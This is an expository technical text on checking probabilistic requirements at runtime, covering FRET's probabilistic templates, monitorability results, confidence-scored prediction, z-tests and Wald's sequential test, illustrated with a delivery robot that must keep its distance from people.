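A requirement with a trigger has the form "if an encounter begins, the robot keeps its distance with probability at least 0.99". The obvious way to formalise it is to write the "if" as an ordinary logical implication and require the implication to hold with probability 0.99. This goes wrong. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so every run without an encounter counts as a success. For runs with at most one encounter,

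$$\Pr(\text{encounter} \rightarrow \text{safe}) = 1 - \Pr(\text{encounter})\,\bigl(1 - \Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{encounter})\bigr).$$

A robot on a night route might have an encounter in one run out of 200 and drive into the person every time. The implication still holds with probability 0.995. In the other 199 runs, it holds only because there is no encounter, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

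Mavridou and colleagues had to deal with this problem when they added probabilities to FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. An engineer using FRET writes requirements in a restricted form of English, and the tool translates them into logic. A requirement has fields for the mode of operation it applies to, the triggering condition, the component, the timing and the response. The robot's requirement could read:

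*upon person_near robot shall with probability >= 0.99 until encounter_over satisfy far*

Mavridou and colleagues considered three positions for the probability. In the table, *start* marks the step when a person comes near, *over* marks the end of the encounter, and W is a form of "until" that also holds if the end never comes.

| Position of the probability | Formula for the robot | Consequence |
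|---|---|---|
| Before everything else | $P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}(\textit{start} \rightarrow (\textit{far}\;\mathbf{W}\;\textit{over}))]$ | one probability for the whole run, trigger included |
| Directly before the response | $\mathbf{G}(\textit{start} \rightarrow (P_{\ge 0.99}[\textit{far}]\;\mathbf{W}\;\textit{over}))$ | no different from an absolute requirement |
| Before the timing (chosen) | $\mathbf{G}(\textit{start} \rightarrow P_{\ge 0.99}[\textit{far}\;\mathbf{W}\;\textit{over}])$ | a separate probability from the start of each encounter |

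When the probability comes before everything else, a requirement with a rare trigger is satisfied vacuously, as on the night route. Mavridou and colleagues reject this position for that reason and because it can't express a probability that applies only to the "then" part of a conditional. When triggers are common, the requirement is instead too hard to satisfy. A robot that passes each encounter with probability 0.99 and has 100 independent encounters in a run would fail, because the probability that it passes all of them is only 0.37.

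When the probability operator applies directly to the response, *far*, any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same result. This is because *far* is either true or false in a given state of a Markov chain, so its probability is 1 or 0. The similar-looking ProbSTL formula avoids this because its probability describes what the robot can infer about a state it doesn't observe directly.

The position before the timing stops runs without an encounter from diluting the probability. The formula is still vacuously true in a model where no encounter can ever begin, but an engineer can rule that out with a second check, $P_{>0}[\mathbf{F}\,\textit{start}]$.

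The meaning of a FRET requirement also depends on its trigger word. "Upon" applies the requirement when a condition becomes true, and "whenever" applies it at every step where the condition is true. With "whenever person_near", the robot would need, at every step of the encounter, a 0.99 probability of success from then on, even when somebody is 1.1 metres away and still walking towards it. A robot that meets the "upon" version could easily fail this one.

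FRET's formula also differs from an ordinary conditional probability. The formula must hold in every state in which an encounter can begin, whereas Pr(safe | encounter) is an average over encounters. The robot that fails every wheelchair user can still meet a requirement on the average, but it violates the formula if the model has a separate state for meeting a wheelchair user. The formula therefore protects only the groups that the modeller has given separate states.

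To check the encounter reading on recorded behaviour, an engineer needs a trace that marks the beginning and end of every encounter, and enough encounters to judge by. One long run can supply enough encounters if they are sufficiently alike, but hours without any encounter add no evidence.

### What FRET can express

The additions raise the number of FRET's templates from 160 to 560. A template is a combination of field types that has its own formula. To test the templates' coverage, Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements and were able to express 334 of them, about 85 per cent.

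| Source of the requirements | Collected | Expressed |
|---|---|---|
| A 2008 catalogue of patterns for probabilistic requirements | 133 | 108 |
| Papers citing that catalogue | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark set for probabilistic verification | 38 | 30 |
| An aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself | 21 | 21 |

Of the 57 failures, 49 come from limits FRET already had in expressing timing. For example, it can't express that a queue fills up "between 0.5 and 2 time units" from now. In the other eight, one probability operator is nested inside another in a way the tool doesn't support.

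The 85 per cent figure applies to a fairly uniform collection of requirements. Most of it descends from one catalogue, and five templates account for 70 per cent of the requirements that FRET could express. At least 179 of the 334 have neither a trigger nor a mode of operation, so for them it makes no difference whether the probability comes first or before the timing. A third of the aircraft requirements depend on a mode such as automatic take-off, compared with about 2 per cent of the rest, and the industrial partner was surprised that the literature uses modes so rarely. Mavridou and colleagues also left requirements that need operators outside PCTL*, including the operator for long-run behaviour, out of the evaluation.

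The aircraft case shows why the translation needs checking. One of its English requirements calls for a runway detector to work "with probability greater than 0.99%", while the FRET version has 0.9999. Read literally, the English would let the detector miss 99 intruding vehicles out of 100. Confirming that the formulas matched the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion with the industrial partner. In an early version of the translation algorithm, a requirement tied to a mode imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. Mavridou and colleagues found this error only by testing the generated formulas on random Markov chains.

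### As a long-run frequency

The fourth reading is about a single run that goes on for ever. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance at step *i*, the requirement is

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\; \frac{\text{number of steps } i \le n \text{ with } d_i \ge 1}{n} \;\ge\; 0.99.$$

The lower limit (lim inf) is defined even for runs whose proportion never converges. Guo and colleagues use this type of requirement to limit the share of time steps at which their robot is too close. Mavridou and colleagues left out the steady-state operator of continuous stochastic logic, a relative of PCTL for continuous time. This operator constrains the probability that the system is in a given kind of state after running for a very long time. If a chain can get from every state to every other, this probability equals the long-run share of time spent in that kind of state on almost every run.

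In other systems the two can differ widely. Suppose one robot in 100 leaves the factory with a broken sensor and comes too close in every run, while the rest never do. A run by a randomly chosen robot is safe with probability 0.99, but no single robot has a success rate of 0.99 over its runs, because 99 in 100 have a rate of 1 and the other has a rate of 0. Testing one robot for years would not reveal the factory's defect rate.

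A frequency also depends on what the engineer counts. If a robot has 100 encounters in a ten-hour day and comes too close for three seconds in each, it is still at a safe distance for 99.2 per cent of the day's 36,000 seconds. This is another form of vacuous satisfaction, because the time between encounters counts as safe. Counting encounters instead of seconds removes the problem.

A lower limit can't be computed from a finite run, so engineers usually measure the frequency over a rolling window, for example by requiring that at most 1 per cent of the last 1,000 encounters were failures. Such a requirement falls outside ordinary temporal logic. Kekatos and colleagues discuss the same problem for an automated fact-checker whose false-positive rate must stay below a bound. They note that past-time LTL, whose operators look backwards, can't state this directly because it has no numeric aggregation.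 Its formulas combine true-or-false statements about steps, and none of its operators turns a stretch of steps into a number.

A finite formula can express a limit on failures within a fixed window. If each step of the trace is the verdict on one encounter, "at most one failure in the last 100" means that no two of the last 100 steps are both failures, and a formula can state this for each of the 4,950 pairs. For "at most ten in the last 1,000", the same method would have to list every group of eleven steps, and there are more than 10²⁵ of them. An encoding that keeps a running count from zero to eleven needs only about 11,000 intermediate formulas, but the engineer has to rebuild it whenever the window or the limit changes.

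LTL cannot encode a limit on the failure rate since deployment. Suppose this rate must never exceed 1 per cent. The robot may then fail once after 99 successes, twice after 198, and so on without end. A monitor has to distinguish all these histories, because each permits a different number of failures, but an LTL monitor has only a finite number of states.

Numeric aggregation solves the problem by adding operators such as counts, sums and averages. A requirement on the past day can then read

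$$\text{COUNT}_{24\,\text{h}}(\textit{failed encounter}) \;\le\; 0.01 \times \text{COUNT}_{24\,\text{h}}(\textit{encounter}).$$

The monitor stores the times and outcomes of the encounters within the window and updates two counters as encounters enter and leave it. Kekatos and colleagues recommend first-order logic with time bounds and aggregation, or a stream language, in which programs compute new streams of numbers from incoming ones. They list MonPoly and TeSSLa among the available tools. The formula also holds on a day without encounters, because both counts are zero, so an engineer may want to require a minimum number of encounters.

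In this way the monitor checks a fact about the recorded trace. A robot that fails each encounter with probability 0.01 will sometimes fail twice within 100 encounters, so it will repeatedly break a 1 per cent limit on windows of that size. The window requirement is therefore stricter than the long-run one. A robot that fails at most once in every window of 100 encounters has a long-run success rate of at least 0.99, but a robot with a long-run rate of 0.99 can still break the limit in many windows.

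### One sentence in four readings

We can now compare the four readings of "The robot stays at least 1 metre from people with probability at least 0.99", using data from two routes. Each run is one delivery. To avoid estimation error, we assume that the proportions in the data are the true probabilities and that the robot repeats these routes forever.

| | Quiet route | Busy route |
|---|---|---|
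| Deliveries, 600 seconds each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Encounters | 100 | 20,000 |
| Encounters in which the robot came too close | 5 | 100 |
| Deliveries with such an encounter | 5 | 100 |
| Seconds spent too close | 20 | 400 |
| Lowest estimated distance (σ = 0.1 m) | 1.15 m | 1.20 m |

The verdicts are:

| Reading | Requirement | Quiet route | Busy route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible runs | $P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}]$ | 0.995, satisfied | 0.90, violated |
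| Present uncertainty | $\mathbf{G}(\Pr(d \ge 1) \ge 0.99)$ | lowest value 0.933, violated | lowest value 0.977, violated |
| Given an encounter | $\Pr(\textit{far}\;\mathbf{W}\;\textit{over} \mid \textit{start}) \ge 0.99$ | 0.95, violated | 0.995, satisfied |
| Long-run frequency | safe share of all seconds ≥ 0.99 | 0.99997, satisfied | 0.9993, satisfied |

No two readings give the same verdicts on both routes. On the quiet route, the robot passes under the "over all runs" reading because 900 of the 1,000 deliveries involve no encounter, although it fails one encounter in 20. On the busy route, it is much less likely to fail any one encounter, but each delivery has 20 encounters in which it could fail. The long-run verdicts depend on counting seconds. If we counted encounters instead, the frequencies would be 0.95 on the quiet route and 0.995 on the busy one, and the verdicts would match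 those for "given an encounter".

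## What one run can and cannot show about a probability

The comparison of the two routes treated the proportions in the data as the true probabilities. A monitor can't do that because it has only one trace, which records outcomes rather than their probabilities.

$\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}$ is a property of a trace, so the complete trace is enough to determine whether it holds. $P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}]$ describes the process that produced the trace, here the robot together with its streets, its weather and the people it meets. Two robots can therefore produce identical traces even though only one meets the requirement.

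### Why a finite trace cannot settle the matter

Suppose that a finite trace *w* is possible under a process *C*, which complies with the requirement, and also under a process *N*, which does not. "Possible" means that *w* has a probability above zero. The monitor's output depends only on the trace, so it must be the same in both cases:

- If the output is *satisfied*, it is wrong whenever *N* produces *w*.
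- If the output is *violated*, it is wrong whenever *C* produces *w*.

Both errors have a positive probability, so a monitor that must never be wrong has to report *inconclusive*.

For $P_{\ge 0.99}[\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}]$, such a pair of processes exists for every finite trace *w*. If *w* contains no violation, *C* can produce *w* and then keep its distance forever, while *N* produces *w* and then comes too close. If *w* contains a violation, *C* can produce *w* with probability 0.01 and otherwise always keep its distance, which just meets the requirement, while *N* produces *w* every time and so fails it.

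These processes are contrived, but ordinary ones lead to the same result. If a robot fails each encounter independently with probability *r*, a particular sequence of *n* encounters with *k* failures has probability

$$r^k (1-r)^{n-k},$$

which is positive for every *r* strictly between 0 and 1. Any record of passes and failures could therefore have come from a robot that fails 0.5 per cent of its encounters or from one that fails 2 per cent.

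The argument holds only for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. A single violation refutes $P_{\ge 1}[\mathbf{G}\,\textit{far}]$, because no compliant process could have produced it. The argument also depends on which processes are possible. If an engineer knew that the robot's failure rate was either zero or 2 per cent, one failure would show that it was 2 per cent.

### A hundred encounters without a violation

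A trace that can't settle the requirement may still be evidence about it. Suppose the robot has had 100 independent encounters and kept its distance in all of them. The probability of this record is

$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

for failure rates of 0.5 and 2 per cent respectively. The record is about 4.6 times as probable for the compliant robot, so it counts in the robot's favour. But a robot with twice the permitted failure rate would still have a 13 per cent chance of producing it.

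The probability that the robot is compliant also depends on what else is known about it. If the two failure rates were equally probable beforehand, that probability rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If nine in ten robots of this model have the higher rate, it rises only from 10 to 34 per cent. The record is even weaker evidence for robots near the limit, because its probability is 0.40 at a failure rate of 0.9 per cent and 0.33 at a rate of 1.1 per cent.

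A longer trace makes errors rarer. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) defines two processes as distinguishable if, for every error level above zero, some monitor can tell them apart with an error probability within that level. Robots with fixed failure rates of 0.5 and 2 per cent are distinguishable, because over enough encounters the share of failures almost certainly comes close to the true rate. Statistical tests rely on this, but their error probability never quite reaches zero.

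### Will this run satisfy the formula?

When a system behaves randomly, the questions "does the system satisfy the probability bound?" and "will this run satisfy the formula?" are easy to confuse. The second is about one trace, including the part that hasn't happened yet, and belongs to the theory of monitorability. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) note in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* that monitorability has several competing definitions.

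One of these definitions has a probabilistic version, which Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues introduced in *On Probabilistic Monitorability* in 2022. In the ordinary version, a monitor is *sound* for a formula if every trace it accepts satisfies the formula and every trace it rejects violates it. It is *complete* if it eventually accepts every infinite trace that satisfies the formula and eventually rejects every one that violates it. The probabilistic version compares probabilities instead of traces. A monitor is probabilistically sound for a formula φ if

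$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{accept}) \le \Pr\nolimits_M(\varphi) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_M(\text{reject}) \le \Pr\nolimits_M(\neg\varphi)$$

for every Markov chain *M*. Reversing both inequalities gives probabilistic completeness.

Aceto and colleagues prove that the two versions coincide, so this one doesn't allow mistakes even on improbable traces. Suppose a monitor accepts some trace that violates φ. One of the Markov chains that the definition covers produces only this trace. On that chain, the monitor accepts with probability 1 and φ holds with probability 0, so the monitor isn't probabilistically sound either. A margin of error doesn't change this, because even if the monitor may accept up to twice as often as φ holds, the limit on this chain is still zero.

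The phrase "every Markov chain" is important here. Take the formula *far* W *over*, which requires the robot to keep its distance until the encounter ends, if it ever does. A monitor can accept when the encounter ends and reject when the robot gets too close. In the Markov chain from the previous section, it accepts with probability 0.975, exactly the probability that the formula holds. The monitor is still not complete, because in another chain, where the person never leaves, the formula holds with probability 1 but the monitor never accepts. This failure would not matter to an engineer who could rule out that chain. Aceto and colleagues conclude that monitoring more properties requires either randomised monitors or some information about the system.

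### A prediction with a confidence score

Fischer's monitor assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, all of them visible, so that the monitor can detect when a state recurs. It also needs a lower bound *p*<sub>min</sub> on the probability of every possible transition, but not the number of states or the transition probabilities themselves.

The monitor works as follows:

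1. It pairs each state of the system with the current state of an automaton for the formula, so that returning to a pair means returning to the same point in the formula as well. If the automaton already determines a final verdict, the monitor reports it.
2. It records every pair visited and every transition taken. If the latest pair is new, it outputs "?".
3. Otherwise, it finds the set of pairs in which the trace is now circling. Recorded transitions lead from each pair in the set to every other, and none leads out.
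4. It predicts that the run will stay in this set. Such a run visits every pair in the set infinitely often with probability 1, which determines whether the formula holds. The output is *true* or *false*.
5. It counts how often the trace has left each pair in the set and takes the smallest count, *m*. The confidence score is

$$\gamma = \left(\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}\right)^{m}.$$

Step 4 uses maximum likelihood. The chain most likely to have produced the trace contains only the transitions in the trace, each with a probability equal to its share of the observed transitions out of the same state.

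The score is based on how a prediction could be wrong. The true chain would need an exit from the set, leading out of some pair with probability at least *p*<sub>min</sub>. The trace has left that pair at least *m* times without using the exit. If we delete the exit and scale up the pair's other transitions so that their probabilities sum to 1, each of those departures becomes more probable by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *p*<sub>min</sub>). So the trace's likelihood under any chain where the prediction could fail is at most 1/γ times its likelihood under the best-fitting chain.

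For example, the robot may be required to return to its dock again and again (G F *docked*). An ordinary monitor would report *inconclusive* forever. If the robot has been cycling between the dock, the street and a customer's door, Fischer's monitor predicts *true*. The prediction is wrong if the street has a ditch from which the robot never returns. For a confidence score of 100, the robot has to leave each state 44 times when *p*<sub>min</sub> is 0.1, 459 times when it is 0.01, and 4,603 times when it is 0.001.

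Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the prediction is correct from some point on and the confidence score then grows without limit. The monitor doesn't signal when that point arrives. A score of 100 doesn't mean that the prediction is 99 per cent likely to be correct. Such a probability would require a distribution over possible systems, which Fischer considers inappropriate because engineers design systems rather than draw them at random.

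The main weakness is the reliance on *p*<sub>min</sub>. Without it, the score would always be 1, because a sufficiently improbable exit makes almost no difference to the likelihood of the trace, as in the impossibility argument. Setting *p*<sub>min</sub> = 0.01 for the delivery robot assumes that no hazard has a probability of one in a thousand, but rare hazards are what safety engineers worry about most. The assumption that states are visible and recur is also strong on a pavement, where hardly any situation repeats exactly.

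Even when all the assumptions hold, the monitor's output doesn't show whether the robot meets the 0.99 bound. For G *far*, the monitor switches permanently to *false* at the first close approach, even if the robot fails only one encounter in a million. Before that, *true* is a prediction that this run will never contain a violation.

A monitor that can restart the system can help it satisfy a formula as well as predict whether it will. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) also assumes a finite chain with visible states, but its basic method needs no *p*<sub>min</sub>. If the formula has a positive probability of holding, then with probability 1 the monitor restarts the system only finitely often and the run after the last restart satisfies the formula.

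For G *far*, the monitor can restart after every violation. For F *docked*, it can abandon the first run after one step, the second after two, and so on until the robot docks. For G F *docked*, a "cautious" monitor restarts as soon as the robot is circling in a set of states that doesn't include the dock. This can be very slow. In one family of chains, the robot would have to pass through a row of *n* states without repeating any of them, which happens in one run in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, or about one in a million for 20 states. A "bold" monitor avoids this by waiting longer each time the robot starts circling in a new set.

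Restarting until a run succeeds reveals little about how often runs succeed. The monitor reaches a satisfying run with probability 1 whether the formula holds in 99 per cent of runs or in 1 per cent, and it never signals that a restart was the last.

### What repeated runs add

Restarting the system is also the most direct way to test the probability bound. Aceto and colleagues consider a system that runs from the same initial state each time, for example once every morning. If a sound and complete monitor accepts *n*<sub>acc</sub> of *n* runs, then *n*<sub>acc</sub>/*n* estimates the probability that the formula holds. If the formula has no such monitor, one monitor that accepts too rarely and another that accepts too often can still estimate a lower and an upper bound on that probability.

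Fischer's monitor offers another way to handle such formulas, because its prediction for each run can replace the missing verdict. Fischer tested this on a family of simulated chains in which a run ends up in one of two regions. The formula holds in the first and fails in the second, and the true probability that it holds is about 0.58. One method divided a fixed budget of steps equally among 100 runs and recorded the monitor's prediction at the end of each. The other stopped each run once the confidence score reached 100 and started the next, until it used up the budget.

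With a small first region, the second method approached 0.58 much sooner. Runs that entered this region reached a score of 100 quickly, which left more steps for the slow runs that went towards the other region. With a larger first region, the advantage disappeared because each run needed many steps to visit every state often enough. Fischer presents this as an illustration, using one artificial family of chains and no real system.

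Some properties of a system take more than one run to refute, even though they involve no probabilities. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) gives the example of a server that must not be able to close the connection at the start if it can also receive a query then. Refuting this takes two runs, one that begins with a query and one that begins with a closure, because each run has only one first action.

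This doesn't always work when the conflict comes later. Suppose that receiving a query must never put a server in a state where answering it and allocating more memory are both possible. In one trace, a query is followed by an answer, and in another, by a memory allocation. The server may still be compliant, because the same query could have led to two different internal states, each allowing only one of the two actions. Achilleos and colleagues can conclude that the server violates the requirement only if they know that receiving a query always leads to the same state. The delivery robot has a similar problem, since two encounters with identical sensor readings may be different situations.

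No number of runs can show with certainty whether a bound such as 0.99 holds, because even a hundred traces are a finite record, and the earlier argument applies to them as it did to one trace. More runs give better evidence, provided that they really are repetitions. Switching the robot off overnight resets its software, but a scratch stays on the lens and the neighbours still remember that the robot tends to cut corners, so one day's run can affect the next.

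### When one run can stand in for many

A single long run can contain many trials of the same step. In a Markov chain, what happens after a visit to a state doesn't depend on how the chain got there, so if the robot is in the state "near" 1,000 times during a run, that run contains 1,000 trials of the next step. Suppose the robot stays near in 600 of them, gets too close in 10, and the person leaves in the other 390. These shares are estimates of the transition probabilities 0.6, 0.01 and 0.39, which gave a failure probability of 0.025 for the encounter in the previous section.

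This requires a fixed process that keeps returning to the states in question. The robots that leave the factory with a broken sensor don't meet this condition. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether automated decisions favour one group, illustrates the same problem with two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If somebody picks a coin at random before every toss, about half the tosses in a long run are heads. If they pick once and keep that coin, about 90 or 10 per cent are heads, depending on the coin.

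The frequency in a single run agrees with the value for the process if the chain can get from every state to every other. Henzinger and colleagues prove this for chains whose average time to return to each state is also finite.

These conditions only guarantee agreement in the limit. A finite run can mislead if the process changes slowly and the monitor can't detect it. Suppose the robot fails 0.1 per cent of its encounters in dry weather and 3 per cent in wet weather, and the weather switches with probability 0.001 after each encounter. In the long run, half the encounters are in each kind of weather, and the failure rate is 1.55 per cent, which is too high. But the robot has at least an 18 per cent chance of starting in dry weather and passing 500 dry encounters in a row. A monitor designed for independent encounters with a fixed failure rate would treat this as strong evidence of compliance,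 because a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass 500 in a row only 0.7 per cent of the time.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) therefore requires an upper limit on the mixing time when the states are hidden. The mixing time is roughly how long the chain runs before its starting state has little effect on its current state. If the limit is τ steps, the paper's error bound for a simple frequency needs 9τ times as many observations as the bound for a fixed coin. An engineer who underestimates how long the weather lasts will stop observing too early.

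### If the process may change arbitrarily

Without any limit on how the process may change, even a very long trace can be worthless as evidence about the future. Cano and colleagues prove this with a coin that always lands tails up to step *k* and always lands heads afterwards. Similarly, one robot design might never fail, while others pass their first *k* encounters and fail every later one, with a different *k* for each design. The perfect design and every design with *k* of at least 100 would produce a record of 100 encounters without a failure with probability 1. In the earlier comparison of fixed failure rates, the same record was 4.6 times as probable under one rate as under the other. Here the ratio is 1, so the record doesn't favour the perfect design over the others with *k* of at least 100.

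In this case, therefore, no monitor can determine the long-run failure rate from data, even if it is allowed to be wrong sometimes. Nor can it determine the failure probability of any one encounter, because the process can change every time, which leaves only one outcome for each probability. A monitor can still report what has already happened, such as the share of failures so far, since this requires only a running count.

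Cano and colleagues list several assumptions that allow a monitor to estimate more. Applied to the robot, they are:

| Assumption about failures | What the monitor needs | What it can estimate from one run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | outcomes | the present probability and the failure rate over any future period |
| Markov chain that returns to every state | outcomes and a label for each state | probabilities over a finite number of future steps |
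| Markov chain with hidden states | outcomes, a limit on the mixing time and a chain that starts in its long-run distribution | the long-run failure rate |
| Probability that changes by known amounts | outcomes and the rule for the change | the present probability and the average so far |
| No restriction | outcomes | nothing beyond the observed share of failures |

The fourth row would apply if engineers corrected the software after every failure and knew that each correction lowered the failure probability by 0.0001. The monitor could then subtract the known changes and estimate the only unknown, the initial failure probability. Engineers rarely know the effect of a correction so precisely.

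The trace can cast doubt on these assumptions, for instance if failures suddenly become common, but it can't establish that they will continue to hold. The grounds for expecting that must come from elsewhere, such as a freeze on software updates or a restriction to streets the robot already serves. An update installed after the hundredth encounter could make a robot that had always kept its distance stop doing so entirely, and nothing in the first hundred encounters would indicate the change.

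## Estimating a probability from repeated events in a run

If the robot's failure probability stays fixed, a single long trace can contain enough encounters to estimate it. The monitor has to find the encounters in the trace, count the failures, and test whether there are more than chance would explain.

### Cutting one trace into samples

Statistical model checking estimates a probability by simulating many runs and counting the successful ones. Sammapun, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Runtime Checking of Probabilistic Properties*, adapted this idea to a monitor that has only one run. They cut the run into samples by pairing a trigger with its outcome. Given that event *a* occurs, how probable is it that event *b* occurs in response? The estimate is

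$$\hat p = \frac{\text{number of } a \text{ followed by a } b \text{ in response}}{\text{number of } a}.$$

In one example, *a* is the start of a task and *b* is its completion before a deadline, which should happen with a probability above 0.8. The method only works for systems whose behavior repeats, such as schedulers and network protocols.

Sammapun and colleagues added the method to MaC (Monitoring and Checking), a runtime verification framework from the University of Pennsylvania. MaC distinguishes events, which happen at an instant, from conditions, which hold for some time. Lee, Sammapun and Sokolsky (2006), in *Run-Time Verification*, illustrate this with the Hundred Years' War. The war is a condition and its battles are events, even though each battle took a while. MaC's language also has operators that produce an event when a condition starts or ends.

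For the delivery robot, "a person is within 5 metres" is a condition, and its start is the trigger. The monitor needs one flag and two counters:

1. When an encounter starts, clear the flag.
2. If the distance falls below 1 metre, set the flag.
3. When the encounter ends, add one to the count of encounters and, if the flag is still clear, add one to the count of successes.

The monitor updates both counters at the end of the encounter because, if it counted failures immediately but successes only at the end, the failure rate would look slightly too high during an encounter.

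Pairing becomes harder when two people are near the robot at the same time, because the monitor must match each close approach to the right encounter. *Statistics and Runtime Verification* (Gauci, Pace and Colombo, 2009) addresses the same problem in LarvaStat, a tool that computes statistics over intervals opened and closed by events. Counting the bytes sent over several simultaneous connections, for example, requires assigning each transmission to the right connection. LarvaStat attaches every interval to an object, such as a connection, and the robot's monitor could attach every encounter to a tracked person. The count then depends on the tracking, so if the perception software loses somebody for a second and gives them a new identity, the monitor counts one encounter as two.

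Gauci and colleagues used LarvaStat to collect twenty statistics on a file-transfer server without changing the server's code. The tool can update a count, a sum or an average from its current value and the newest event, so it doesn't have to store the trace. But it has no test for whether a proportion differs from the required one by more than chance would explain.

### The z-test

MaC does have such a test. It calculates a z-score, which in its usual form is

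$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the required probability and *n* is the number of samples. The denominator is the standard deviation that $\hat p$ would have if the true probability were exactly *p*<sub>0</sub>. So z measures how many standard deviations the observed proportion lies from the required one. For a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, the monitor reports a violation when z is below −1.645.

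Suppose the robot keeps its distance in 98 per cent of encounters and the requirement is 99 per cent. After 100 encounters, z is about −1.0 and the monitor reports nothing, but after 1,000, z is about −3.2 and it reports a violation. The results should differ, because 20 failures in 1,000 independent encounters are much stronger evidence of a violation than 2 in 100.

The 5 per cent figure is approximate because it assumes that the number of failures follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit when the expected number is one. A robot that fails in exactly 1 per cent of encounters has a 7.9 per cent chance of failing at least three times in 100 encounters, which is enough to push z below −1.645 and cause a false alarm. With 1,000 encounters, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5 per cent. For small samples, an engineer can calculate the exact probability from the binomial distribution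 instead.

The lack of a report from the monitor is weak evidence of compliance. A robot that fails 2 per cent of its encounters, twice the permitted rate, has only a 32 per cent chance of triggering a report within 100 encounters.

MaC applies the test to a sliding window of the most recent samples, so that old successes don't mask a recent problem. Suppose the robot fails 4 of its first 900 encounters and then, on a crowded afternoon, 5 of the next 100. Its success rate is 0.991 over all 1,000 encounters, which meets the requirement, but only 0.95 over the last 100, where z is −4.0. The engineer has to choose a window length, and testing one window after another increases the chance of a false alarm.

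Sammapun and colleagues applied the technique to wireless sensor networks, in which small devices measure conditions such as temperature and light and send each other their readings by radio. These networks produce many repeated events. In a case study, the same group used MaC on a simulator with SURGE, a program that relays readings from device to device. One obstacle was that it was unclear how such a program should behave, and a monitor needs a stated requirement to check against.

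### Why MaC excludes lasting conditions

MaC allows probabilities on events but not on conditions. A probability on a condition might seem just as natural, such as a requirement that the robot is at a safe distance with probability 0.99 while a person is near. A monitor could count the samples in which a person is near and calculate the share of those in which the robot is at least 1 metre away.

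The problem is that the number of samples then depends on how often the monitor takes them. Suppose people are near the robot for 100 seconds in total and the robot is too close for 2 of those seconds.

| Sampling rate | Samples | Safe samples | Safe share | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a second | 100 | 98 | 0.98 | −1.0 | no violation reported |
| 10 times a second | 1,000 | 980 | 0.98 | −3.2 | violation reported |
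| 100 times a second | 10,000 | 9,800 | 0.98 | −10.1 | violation reported |

The robot did the same thing in all three rows, but the verdict changed because the sampling rate did. Measuring the duration of the condition instead of counting samples doesn't help, because the result then depends on whether the engineer measures in seconds or milliseconds. Sammapun and colleagues warn that most other monitoring frameworks with probabilistic properties are built on conditions, so they would have the same inconsistency if they added a statistical test.

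Counting encounters avoids most of the problem, since sampling more often doesn't make more people walk past, but the count can still depend on the sampling rate. Lee and colleagues note that what counts as instantaneous depends on the granularity of time, and something similar is true of what counts as one encounter. If somebody stands almost exactly 5 metres away, a noisy sensor may place them alternately inside and outside the limit several times a second, and faster sampling will then record more encounters. The engineer can prevent this by ending an encounter only when the person is, say, 6 metres away.

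### What dependent samples are worth

The z-test went wrong on the faster samples because it treats them as independent, which readings a tenth of a second apart are not.

A simple model shows how much evidence is left. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring samples is ρ, between samples two steps apart ρ², and so on. For a long trace, the variance of the observed proportion is then larger than for independent samples by a factor of about

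$$1 + 2(\rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Dividing the number of samples by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would estimate the proportion equally well. For ρ = 0.8 the factor is 9, so 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 111. In this model a violation lasts about five samples on average, or half a second at ten samples a second.

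If we calculate z for the second row of the table with 111 samples instead of 1,000, it rises from −3.2 to −1.1. This is close to the −1.0 from sampling once a second, so the two verdicts no longer contradict each other. A monitor could therefore allow probabilities on conditions if the correlation were known. It would usually have to estimate this from the same trace, which is difficult when violations are rare, because 1,000 samples with ten bad ones may contain only two or three separate incidents.

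The same formula applies to dependent encounters. If neighbouring encounters have a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.5, and 1,000 encounters provide as much evidence as 667 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the correlation fades quickly. Wet weather that lasts for hundreds of encounters would reduce the evidence much more, even if the correlation between neighbouring encounters were small.

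### Wald's sequential test

The z-test assumes that the engineer fixed the number of samples in advance, whereas Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the number depend on the results. The tester chooses two hypotheses and, after each observation, calculates how much more probable the data are under one than under the other (*Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, "Sequential Probability Ratio Test").

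Suppose the two hypotheses are failure rates of 1 and 3 per cent. After *n* encounters with *k* failures, the likelihood ratio is

$$\lambda_n = \left(\frac{0.03}{0.01}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Every failure triples the ratio, and every clean encounter lowers it by about 2 per cent. To keep both error rates at about 5 per cent, the tester accepts the 3 per cent rate if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, accepts the 1 per cent rate if it falls to 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, and otherwise continues the test.

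| Record so far | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clean encounters | 0.13 | continue |
| 145 clean encounters | 0.052 | accept 1 per cent |
| 3 failures in a row | 27 | accept 3 per cent |
| 10 clean encounters, then 3 failures | 22 | accept 3 per cent |
| 100 clean encounters, then 3 failures | 3.5 | continue |
| 100 clean encounters, then 5 failures | 32 | accept 3 per cent |

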